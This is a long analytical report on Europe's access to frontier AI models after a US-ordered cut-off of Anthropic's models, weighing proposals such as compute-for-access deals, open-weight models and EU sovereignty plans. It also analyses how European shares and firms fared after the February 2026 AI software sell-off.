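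Shortages could have the same effect without any order. Computing power is scarce, and AI companies may serve their home customers first if they can't serve everyone. Europe's gains from applied AI depend on low prices and reliable access, and it may get neither if companies serve it last.

### Catching up or buying access

A strategy for Europe published by a group of experts in September also proposed a way to deal with this dependence. The economist Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, convened the group. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, was responsible for the final text. Margrethe Vestager, the EU's former competition commissioner, and Leo Varadkar, a former Irish prime minister, sat on the group's council.

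The council reviewed *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), but a separate team of researchers led the drafting. The paper received no funding or editorial direction from a company, a government or an EU institution. Its contributors do not necessarily agree with all of it, so the famous names on the council are weak evidence for any single figure in it. The paper is also not fully independent support for *Europe 2031*, because Philip Fox and Michiel Bakker worked on both, according to the paper's list of contributors.

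The strategy starts from the possibility that AI will transform the economy, science and world politics within a few years, faster than any earlier technology. Access to the best models would then be essential for prosperity and security, and Europe has not secured it. The strategy admits that these premises can be disputed, but argues that Europe can't wait for proof because data centres take years to build. Many of its proposals, such as faster permits and better protection against cyberattacks, would be useful even if AI developed more slowly.

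Europe could build its own frontier models or secure access to foreign ones. The strategy estimates that a serious attempt to build them would cost €800 billion over three years. Nič reports that its writers think a half-hearted attempt is probably the worst option. That makes sense if customers pay mainly for the best model. According to the strategy, the market pays a hundred times more for American frontier models than for a European model close behind them, so half the money might buy far less than half the benefit.

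The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* estimates that a joint European AI institute would need only €30–35 billion over its first three years, about one twenty-fifth as much. But the institute would have a different aim and could be valuable without matching OpenAI or Anthropic, so €35 billion would be a poor estimate of the cost of catching up with them.

The group therefore recommends an exchange it calls "compute for access". American and Chinese AI companies are short of sites where they can build data centres quickly. France, Scandinavia, Spain and Portugal have cheap electricity, and old industrial sites in Germany and Poland have large grid connections. A European country would offer a site and a fast permit. In return, the AI company would sign a contract giving European customers the same access as its customers at home, including access to restricted programmes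 like the one for Mythos in April.

A company can't move a data centre worth tens of billions of euros out of Europe, which gives the host country a way to enforce the contract. If the company broke the contract, it could lose its cheap electricity and, in an extreme case, its chips.

This would work well against a company that wanted to favour its home customers, but less well against an order from Washington. In June Anthropic would have had to choose between breaking a European contract and disobeying its own government, and it would surely have broken the contract. The penalty would have fallen on Anthropic, not on the officials who gave the order. Still, an AI company with so much at stake in Europe would have a strong reason to lobby against such an order before it came.

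The plan is also very large. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the group wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI data-centre capacity by 2030, up from about 5%. Schnitzer said that Europe needed another 45 gigawatts by then to avoid depending on foreign powers for data centres, and that this would take about €1.3 trillion of investment (trend, *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb*, 2026).

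To triple its share of the world's AI capacity to 15%, Europe would have to far more than triple its own capacity, because the rest of the world is building too. Adding 45 gigawatts to the 1.5 that Juijn and colleagues count would make Europe's AI capacity 31 times as large. The resulting 46.5 gigawatts would be 15% of the world total only if that total were about 310 gigawatts, roughly ten times the present level.

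The €1.3 trillion is more than the €800 billion that the group considers too expensive, but foreign companies would pay for much of the construction and expect to earn the money back from customers. Europe would have to find most of the €800 billion itself and would carry the risk that its models failed. Relying on foreign companies would be safer, but Europe would give up much of the profit.

The electricity would be a problem for European industry. At full power all year, 45 gigawatts would use about 394 terawatt-hours, roughly a seventh of what the EU now generates. Unless Europe built new power stations at the same speed, manufacturers, many of which already find electricity too expensive, would have to compete with data centres for it. *The smart second mover* puts European energy costs at two to three times the American level and advises against joining the race at all. The cheap regions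 in the strategy are exceptions to that average, and their electricity would become more expensive if every AI company moved there.

The strategy calls the adoption of AI important and urgent, but leaves it outside its scope. Its proposal is closer to a condition on the case for applying AI than a rejection of it. Europe can profit from using foreign models if someone first makes sure that it can keep using them.

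### Open-weight models and several suppliers

Companies can protect themselves without waiting for governments, for example by using open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy on a server in Prague, and its owner pays no fee for each use. Kilo's *Europe Needs An AI Strategy* describes such models as Europe's default choice. According to the paper, six of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese, and most of these had open weights.

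China's commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report that Kilo cites. The limits would also cover open models and might start with future releases. European users could keep the versions they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind every month, and users would still need computing power to run them.

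The delay matters more for some work than for other work. A model that is six months behind can still summarise contracts or sort invoices. But in cybersecurity, an attacker with a newer model may find weaknesses that the defender's older one misses. In its July action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the Commission says open models can already strengthen Europe's defences, but it treats frontier models as a separate and critical need.

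Using several suppliers protects a company against price rises and trouble at any one of them. The June order named only Anthropic's models, so a company with a working connection to another supplier could switch. But two American suppliers are subject to the same government. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of failing in a given year for its own reasons, and there is also a 3% chance that Washington restricts all American models.

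| Suppliers | Chance of losing all of them in one year |
|---|---|
| One American | 7.9% |
| Two American | 3.2% |
| One American and one European | 0.4% |

A second American supplier removes more than half of the risk, but almost none of the part that comes from the US government. A European supplier removes most of that part too. Its model may be weaker, but a company can manage with a weaker model for a few weeks more easily than with no model.

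### European data centres, Mistral and ASML

A data centre in Europe gives its users capacity nearby and keeps their data on European soil, but if it runs Claude or another closed American model, the model's owner can still disable that model. The equipment also makes Europe dependent on America. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has toured European capitals to sell data centres for "sovereign" AI, but The Innovator's *Focus On AI* points out that Nvidia's chips, software and certified partners all stay under American corporate and legal control. After an export ban, chips already in place would keep working for a while, but the data centre's owner would have trouble expanding it or replacing chips that failed.

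European data centres are therefore most useful when they run models that Europeans control. The main candidate to supply them is Mistral, Europe's leading model developer. It is based in Paris, so an American order to cut off foreigners would not bind Mistral as it bound Anthropic. Mistral would still need chips, and its models trail the American ones.

Money explains much of the gap. In June Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion (around €3 billion), less than half a percent of the strategy's estimate for catching up. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at the University of Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should build smaller and more efficient models. She doubted that closing the gap would justify the cost of a race if those models were only a few percentage points worse than the best. Her advice suits routine office work, where a small difference rarely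 matters, but it is riskier for cyber-defence and for companies whose rivals use the best model available.

Some politicians propose pooling Europe's computing power with that of other countries. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. This would spread the cost, but it can't close the gap. The United States, China and the EU together have about 95% of the world's AI computing power, so even if the EU joined with every country except the United States and China, the pool would hold only about 10%.

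Europe does have ASML, which makes machines that every maker of the most advanced AI chips needs. Stanciuc reports that the September strategy urges willing EU countries to use such chokepoints. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* recommends treating digital sovereignty as "leverage, not autarky". A credible threat to withhold the machines might deter Washington from a long cut-off, or help Europe negotiate guaranteed access.

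Threatening an embargo on ASML's machines would be much less useful in a crisis like the one in June. Chip factories already have their machines, so an embargo would take months or years to reduce the supply of chips, while Anthropic's customers lost access to its models at once. ASML also sells almost everything outside Europe, so an embargo would cost it most of its revenue, and the Netherlands would bear much of the damage on behalf of the whole EU. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* concludes that Europe has only limited leverage in the AI supply chain. ASML is probably most useful as leverage in slow negotiations, before either side has cut off supplies or access.

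### The EU's plans for technological sovereignty

On 3 June, before the cut-off later that month, the Commission presented a package for chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. One of its two main bills, the Cloud and AI Development Act, aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission put the investment needed at €422 billion over a decade but did not say exactly who would provide it.

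The Commission's target of tripling data centre capacity in five to seven years implies growth of about 17% to 25% a year. If the world's AI capacity grew tenfold in the same period and Europe's only tripled, Europe's share would fall from 5% to 1.5%. The target covers data centres of every kind, so Europe's AI capacity could grow faster than the total. But the Commission's plan is still far smaller than the one Schnitzer's group wants.

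The package would also leave most of the cloud market open to American companies, since only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who heads an industry campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened its rules on buying European under pressure from Washington. European AI Forum, which represents AI companies, wants public buyers to prefer European suppliers and authorities to check how far they depend on foreign AI. Its members would gain from the preference, but the check would be useful to everyone, because authorities need to know which systems they rely on before they can prepare backups.

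In July the Commission added measures that respond more directly to the cut-off. The Record reports that the Commission will set criteria for giving EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and researchers access to advanced models. It will also prepare for a company or foreign government withdrawing a model, and consider buying access jointly. A joint contract would give Europe more bargaining power than thousands of separate ones, but it would be as vulnerable to an order from Washington as "compute for access".

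On 30 July the EU invited bids for seven AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training AI. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) puts the available support at nearly €10 billion, or about €1.4 billion per site. At Schnitzer's implied price of €29 billion per gigawatt, the whole sum would pay for about a third of a gigawatt. Private investors would have to supply most of the money for anything larger.

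By the autumn the EU's aims had become hard to follow. On 2 November, *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the Commission was now concentrating on the industrial use of AI instead of developing its own highly capable models. Eleven days later, after a summit in Dublin, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe needed €500 billion, partly for more computing power and its own top models, according to trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026).

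If the September estimate is right, €500 billion is too little to catch up, especially since it also has to pay for other things. It could still pay for European models as a backup, but the Commission would have to accept that they might never match the best American ones and choose its spending accordingly. Tarkowski and Sieker warn in *Public AI Policy Brief* that without such a clear purpose, Europe could spend billions and become more dependent, for example by filling its new data centres with foreign technology.

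Von der Leyen expects the €500 billion to come from private investors and the next long-term EU budget, and has promised a separate proposal on financing technological sovereignty. Earlier programmes give some reason for doubt. *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* (Gupta, 2026) finds that the EU usually meets its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market for it, and misses them when it relies on private money. A planned €50 billion fund for European technology companies also relies on private money.

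After the Dublin summit, French president Emmanuel Macron proposed that Europe give its own companies their first large AI contracts. The proposal fits Gupta's finding better than another investment fund does, because a guaranteed customer makes it easier for a company like Mistral to borrow and build. But customers would be worse off if the European product were inferior or more expensive. For a manufacturer that hopes to gain from cheap AI, a strict requirement to buy European AI could cost more than an occasional cut-off.

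The timetable may be the hardest part. On 30 November the EU's special envoy for AI industrial strategy presented a plan for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, and said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). That period ends between November 2027 and May 2028. Part of the money is supposed to come from the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments are still negotiating, as 59 European scientists and business leaders noted in The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). Even on the envoy's longer estimate, that budget would have been running for only five months by the deadline.

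## How European shares and firms fared after February

Ten months after the sell-off, share prices, fundraising and company results provide evidence on whether it was an opportunity for Europe. "Opportunity" could mean that European shares became cheap enough to buy, that investors moved money into European markets, or that European companies grew stronger. These outcomes can conflict, because European shares stop being cheap if enough money flows into them. A low share price also suits the buyer better than the company. To raise €1 billion, a company has to issue 20 million new shares at €50 each, but nearly 29 million at €35.

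### Bargains among the February losers

Some banks thought the selling had made good companies cheap. Graeme Evans (2026), in *AI software sell-off*, collected their opinions on 4 February, when RELX was trading at 2,153p. Deutsche Bank called the company a "mispriced AI beneficiary" because it expected AI tools to make good data more valuable. Its price target was 3,700p, 72% above the trading price, and Bank of America's was 4,500p, 109% above. RELX would have had to rise about 20% just to return to its 2 February price. Evans disclosed that he owned RELX shares.

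LSEG's shares had fallen more than 40% in a year, although analysts' earnings forecasts had barely changed. UBS saw value in the shares at 14 times expected earnings for 2027. But it thought a real recovery would require evidence that LSEG could benefit from AI, raise its prices or make money from its partnership with Microsoft.

Nick Train, whose Finsbury investment trust had more than a fifth of its money in RELX and LSEG, saw the lower valuations as an opportunity. He said that other investors might change their minds if the two companies' revenue clearly grew faster in 2026. Some of RELX's divisions have grown faster, but the group as a whole has not.

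In Morningstar's *European Software Stocks*, published in late February, strategist Michael Field said European software shares could recover over the next 12 to 18 months. Field and analysts at Bank of America named SAP, RELX, Amadeus, Capgemini and Sage among the likely winners. They did not include Wolters Kluwer, whose shares had just dipped after it reported slightly weaker revenue than expected and announced more spending on AI.

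Field's forecast period ends between February and August 2027, so his forecast has not failed yet. Searches found no December prices for RELX, Wolters Kluwer or SAP, so the return on a February purchase is unknown. Leaving aside dividends and exchange rates, someone who bought RELX at 2,153p has done better than the STOXX Europe 600, an index of 600 European companies, if the shares are above about 2,290p.

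Buying shares cheaply would not necessarily make Europe richer, even if they recovered. If RELX's share price recovers, the buyers gain what the February sellers gave up, and those buyers could as easily be American funds as European savers.

### Share indices since February

The table compares closing levels on 2 February, the day before the heaviest selling, with those on 4 December. Wolfgang Steubing AG's *Morning News* (2026) gives the February levels of every index except the STOXX 600. Reuters' *European shares hit record highs, focus shifts to earnings* (2026) gives the STOXX 600 as 622.46 on the morning of 3 February, up 0.8%, which implies a close of about 617.5 on 2 February. The December levels come from Safa's *أسهم أوروبا تصعد لأسبوع ثان على التوالي مع تحول المستثمرين لأسواق المنطقة* (2026), Moneycab's *US-Schluss* (2026) and trend.at's *Euro-Stoxx-50 schließt mit Minus 0,3 Prozent*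 (2026).

| Index | 2 February | 4 December | Change in euros | Change in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOXX Europe 600 | about 617.5 | 656.50 | up 6.3% | down 2.8% |
| Euro Stoxx 50 (large euro-zone companies) | 6,007.51 | 6,201.54 | up 3.2% | down 5.6% |
| DAX (large German companies) | 24,797.52 | 25,917.05 | up 4.5% | down 4.4% |
| Nasdaq-100 | 25,738.61 | 26,895 | up 14.2% | up 4.5% |
| Dow Jones (30 large American companies) | 49,407.66 | 50,761 | up 12.3% | up 2.7% |

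The currency matters more than the choice of index. The European Central Bank's reference rate, as given in the German market report *Währung*, fell from $1.1809 per euro on 2 February to $1.0801 on 4 December. The euro lost 8.5% against the dollar, so a European who held American shares over that period gained 9.3% from the exchange rate alone.

In local currency, the STOXX 600 rose 6.3% and the Nasdaq-100 rose 4.5%. An investor who hedged against currency movements would have done slightly better in Europe, before the cost of hedging. Without hedging, the Nasdaq-100 was ahead by seven or eight percentage points in both euros and dollars. An American who moved money into the STOXX 600 on 2 February had a small loss by December, before dividends.

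Counting dividends would narrow the gap a little, because European companies tend to pay out more than those in the Nasdaq-100. The DAX figure includes dividends but the other four do not, so the STOXX 600 looks slightly worse than it was, and the DAX slightly better by comparison.

The result also depends heavily on the dates. The Nasdaq-100 fell another 2.6% on 4 December, so the day before it had been about 7% above its 2 February level, in dollars. Starting from the first week's low makes an even bigger difference. finanzen.ch's *Nasdaq 100* gives a close of 24,548.69 for 5 February, and the index rose 9.6% from there to 4 December, twice as much as from 2 February.

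### Why small technology holdings work both ways

Europe's main indices barely moved while RELX and its peers were falling. On 3 February the DAX lost only 0.07%, far less than the Nasdaq-100, according to the next day's market sheet from Wolfgang Steubing AG. On 4 February the STOXX 600 closed at a record 618.12. Gains in telecom and consumer shares offset falls in software and a sharp drop in healthcare shares led by the drug maker Novo Nordisk, as Devdiscourse's *European Markets Close at Record High Despite Sectoral Swings* (2026) reported.

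An index's return is the average of its companies' returns, weighted by market value. If technology has weight w, the index returns w × (technology's return) + (1 − w) × (the return on everything else). The table applies this formula to two imaginary indices.

| | Technology shares | All other shares | Index with 10% technology | Index with 50% technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | down 20% | up 2% | down 0.2% | down 9% |
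| Boom | up 30% | up 5% | up 7.5% | up 17.5% |

Because technology makes up 10% of the index, the slump barely moved it, but the index also missed most of the boom. This protection has had a long-term downside for Europe, whose share of the market value of the world's technology, media and telecom companies fell from 30% in 2000 to 7% in 2024, according to *Europe has produced tech champions* (Green, 2026).

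Figures from the research firm AlphaValue show that gains at metals companies and banks more than offset the losses from the AI sell-off. AlphaValue's *A Jolly Nasty Mess Is Unfolding* reports that 29 European companies that investors had sold on fears about AI were down 14% for the year by early February and worth €630 billion together. If the average fall applies to the group's total value, they had lost about €103 billion. Metals companies had risen 19% to €640 billion, a gain of about €102 billion, and banks had gained roughly €144 billion.

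Technology shares also don't all move together. On 4 December investors sold chip companies, and the European suppliers AT&S and Soitec each fell more than 5%, while Capgemini rose 4% and SAP 2%. In February it was software companies that fell. An index of European technology shares contains both kinds of company, so gains in one group can hide losses in the other. Such an index is also a poor measure of the February losses because two of the companies that fell, RELX and LSEG, are a publisher and an exchange operator.

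### From the summer records to the autumn fall

European shares set new records in summer, partly because of AI. Taborda (2026), in *European Stocks Rise to Record High*, described a worldwide technology rally on 31 July, with ASML up 3.4% and the German chipmaker Infineon up 6.8%. Lakshmi, Mathur and P (2026), in *Europe’s STOXX 600 closes at record high*, reported that the index closed at a record 656.86 on 4 August, helped by technology shares, good company results and falling oil prices. Investors who had bought European shares to avoid AI therefore owed part of their gain to AI suppliers.

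Novinky's *Akcie spojené s AI se propadly* (2026) reported that shares in AI companies fell sharply in one week in October, as investors began to doubt that the huge spending on chips and data centres would pay off. Analysts described the fall as a sobering-up after unusually fast growth and did not think a bubble had burst. The worry was more like February's doubts about Amazon's and Oracle's spending than the fear that had hurt legal publishers.

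The American elections in early November added to the pressure. Democrats won, and some successful candidates had responded to public opposition to new data centres. The STOXX 600 stayed near its record at first, although technology shares lagged, according to The Irish Times' *Europe’s STOXX 600 hovers near all-time high* (2026).

European shares held up less well in November than they had in February. dpa-AFX's *Aktien Europa Schluss* (2026) reported that another technology sell-off on 20 November pushed the leading euro-zone index to its lowest level since May. ASML and SAP have a larger weight in that index than in the broader STOXX 600. The STOXX 600 must also have been down to about 625, since it gained nearly 5% over the next two weeks to reach 656.50. At about 625, it was only about 1% above its 2 February level, so most of the ten-month gain in the table came in the final two weeks.

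Worries about AI returned on 4 December. trend.at cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets for the quarter and had not grown since the end of September. Nvidia's shares fell almost 8%, partly because of a report that it would have to postpone a quarterly filing. Jürgen Molnar of the broker RoboMarkets thought the technology sector's gains earlier in the week had probably been only a technical rebound.

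### Whether money moved to Europe

Safa attributed European shares' good fortnight to investors escaping the American AI sell-off. In the week to 4 December, the STOXX 600 rose 2% and the S&P 500 only about 0.3%. Industrial and defence companies produced most of the European gain, which roughly fits the case for European industry. But defence companies get their orders from governments and would have had them even without cheaper software.

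A rise in share prices does not show how much money came in. Every buyer needs a seller, so prices can rise without any inflow if existing owners ask for more. Fund-flow figures, which count the money entering and leaving investment funds, would be a better measure, although they would not show why investors moved their money. Searches found no such figures for this period.

The exchange rate is weak evidence of whether investors moved money from America to Europe. An American who buys shares in Frankfurt has to exchange dollars for euros, so a large move into Europe should support the euro. But the euro fell to $1.0853 on 1 December, its lowest level since April 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *Devisen* (2026), and it was lower still three days later. Investors could have bought European shares while protecting themselves against a falling euro, and other currency trades may have outweighed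 their purchases. Still, the fall does not suggest a lasting move out of American assets.

Some money also moved between European companies, which helps some at the expense of others and requires no new money from abroad. On 12 February, traders flocked to European makers of AI equipment, according to Reuters' *UPDATE 1-European shares at record high on earnings boost* (2026). Shares in the French electrical company Legrand rose 5.8% after it reported strong demand from data centres.

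### Anthropic's share sale and Europe's start-ups

Anthropic, whose tools had upset the market in February, held the largest initial public offering to date in November. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Více než 80 miliard dolarů. Firma Anthropic uskutečnila největší primární veřejnou nabídku* (2026). Anthropic had first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but raised both the number and the price because demand was so strong. About $79 billion went to the company and the rest to its co-founders, who sold some of their own shares.

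The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, four times as much as in February. That is within Langr's range for the combined value of all of Europe's listed software, internet platform and IT services companies, and more than twice what AlphaValue's 29 AI victims were worth together in February.

On 24 November, Anthropic's shares dropped 7.6% in early trading to $80.95, 2.5% below the offer price, according to Novinky's *Trh vystřízlivěl. Akcie Anthropiku padly pod upisovací cenu* (2026). On 4 December, while OpenAI's problems were pulling down other AI shares, Anthropic rose more than 4% to a new record, which puts it above the roughly $87.60 it had traded at before the November drop.

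European start-ups raise much less money than American ones. In 2024, Europe attracted only about a sixth as much AI venture funding as the United States, according to Candelon and colleagues. Totals for 2026 are not complete, but individual deals show the gap. Anthropic raised about $109 billion from its February funding round and its share sale, around 100 times the $1.1 billion that Legora raised in two rounds this year. Anthropic is an extreme case, and a public share sale is not venture funding, but SpaceX had set the previous record for a share sale only five months earlier, raising $75 billion in June. A European company that wants to become very large has no comparable source of money at home.

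European technology has done better over the longer term. Green reports that venture investment in European start-ups nearly quadrupled between 2015 and 2025, growth of about 15% a year. More technology workers also now move from the United States to Europe than the other way. Both changes began well before February, so the sell-off did not cause them.

European savers can buy Anthropic's stock and profit if it rises, and small Czech investors could buy it from the first day of trading. But European investors' money would pay for data centres and research that are mostly in America.

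### European companies that use AI

Green argues that Europe's most successful technology companies grew by using other people's inventions well. ASML bought specialised parts from other companies, while its Japanese competitor Nikon tried to develop the technology itself. Lovable, a Swedish company whose product lets people build software with AI, has relied mainly on Anthropic's models to become one of Europe's most valuable start-ups. Like Legora, it depends on a supplier that could compete with it or lose permission to serve foreign customers.

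According to a Bank for International Settlements working paper that Green cites, adopting AI raised labour productivity in European firms by around 4% in the short run without reducing employment. Firms that also invested in software, data and training gained more. If companies employing two fifths of Europe's workers achieved the same 4%, output per hour across the economy would rise by about 1.6%. That would be useful, but it would make up for only a small part of many years of slow growth.

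American companies may gain more from AI than European ones. Green reports that 32% of workers in six European countries use AI, compared with 43% in the United States. If AI raised each user's productivity equally, the United States would gain about a third more than these countries. European firms could then grow stronger and still lose ground to American competitors.

### Oil, interest rates and chance

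The indices responded to much more than AI. The Iran war began less than four weeks after the February selling, and expensive energy hurts Europe more than the United States, which produces more of its own oil and gas. Lakshmi and Mathur still mention unease about the war and energy markets in August, in *European stocks touch record high as earnings, tech gains lift sentiment*. By December more oil was passing through the Strait of Hormuz again, and the German bank LBBW expected an oil surplus of about one million barrels a day for the quarter. Some of Europe's weakness in spring and some of its recovery since would have happened without any change in AI.

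The effect of interest rates is harder to separate from that of AI because both can produce the same pattern. In the valuation formula C/(r − g), raising the discount rate r from 9% to 10% reduces a company's value by 20% if its annual growth rate g is 5%, but by only 11% if g is 1%. A rise in rates therefore hits fast-growing software companies harder than slow-growing ones, much as fear of AI does. In December, investors were still considering further American rate increases, although weak job figures had made these look less likely.

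Researchers usually isolate the effect of a piece of news by looking at a very short period. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market and subtract that from its actual move that day. On 3 February RELX fell more than 14% while the STOXX 600 rose by less than 0.1%, so the market's movement explains almost none of the loss. This shows that the cause was specific to companies like RELX, as traders believed at the time.

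The method fails over ten months because unrelated news accumulates. Suppose RELX typically moves 1.5% a day for company-specific reasons, and these daily moves are independent. Over about 215 trading days, the typical cumulative move is 1.5% × √215, or about 22%, so a 14% loss stands out on one day but not over the full period.

Chance could also explain the gap between the indices. If the daily returns of the STOXX 600 and the Nasdaq-100 typically differ by one percentage point, chance alone could easily put the indices 15 points apart by December. The actual gap, measured in euros, was about eight points.

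Comparing companies within Europe removes some of this noise, because they all face the same war and the same central banks. In early February the 25 European companies that AlphaValue listed as beneficiaries of AI were up 18% for the year, 32 percentage points ahead of the 29 it listed as victims. But AlphaValue had picked the victims because investors were already selling their shares over fears about AI, so part of the gap comes from how it picked them. A fairer test would choose both groups before the selling began, based on each company's products and customers, and then follow their shares and profits for several years.
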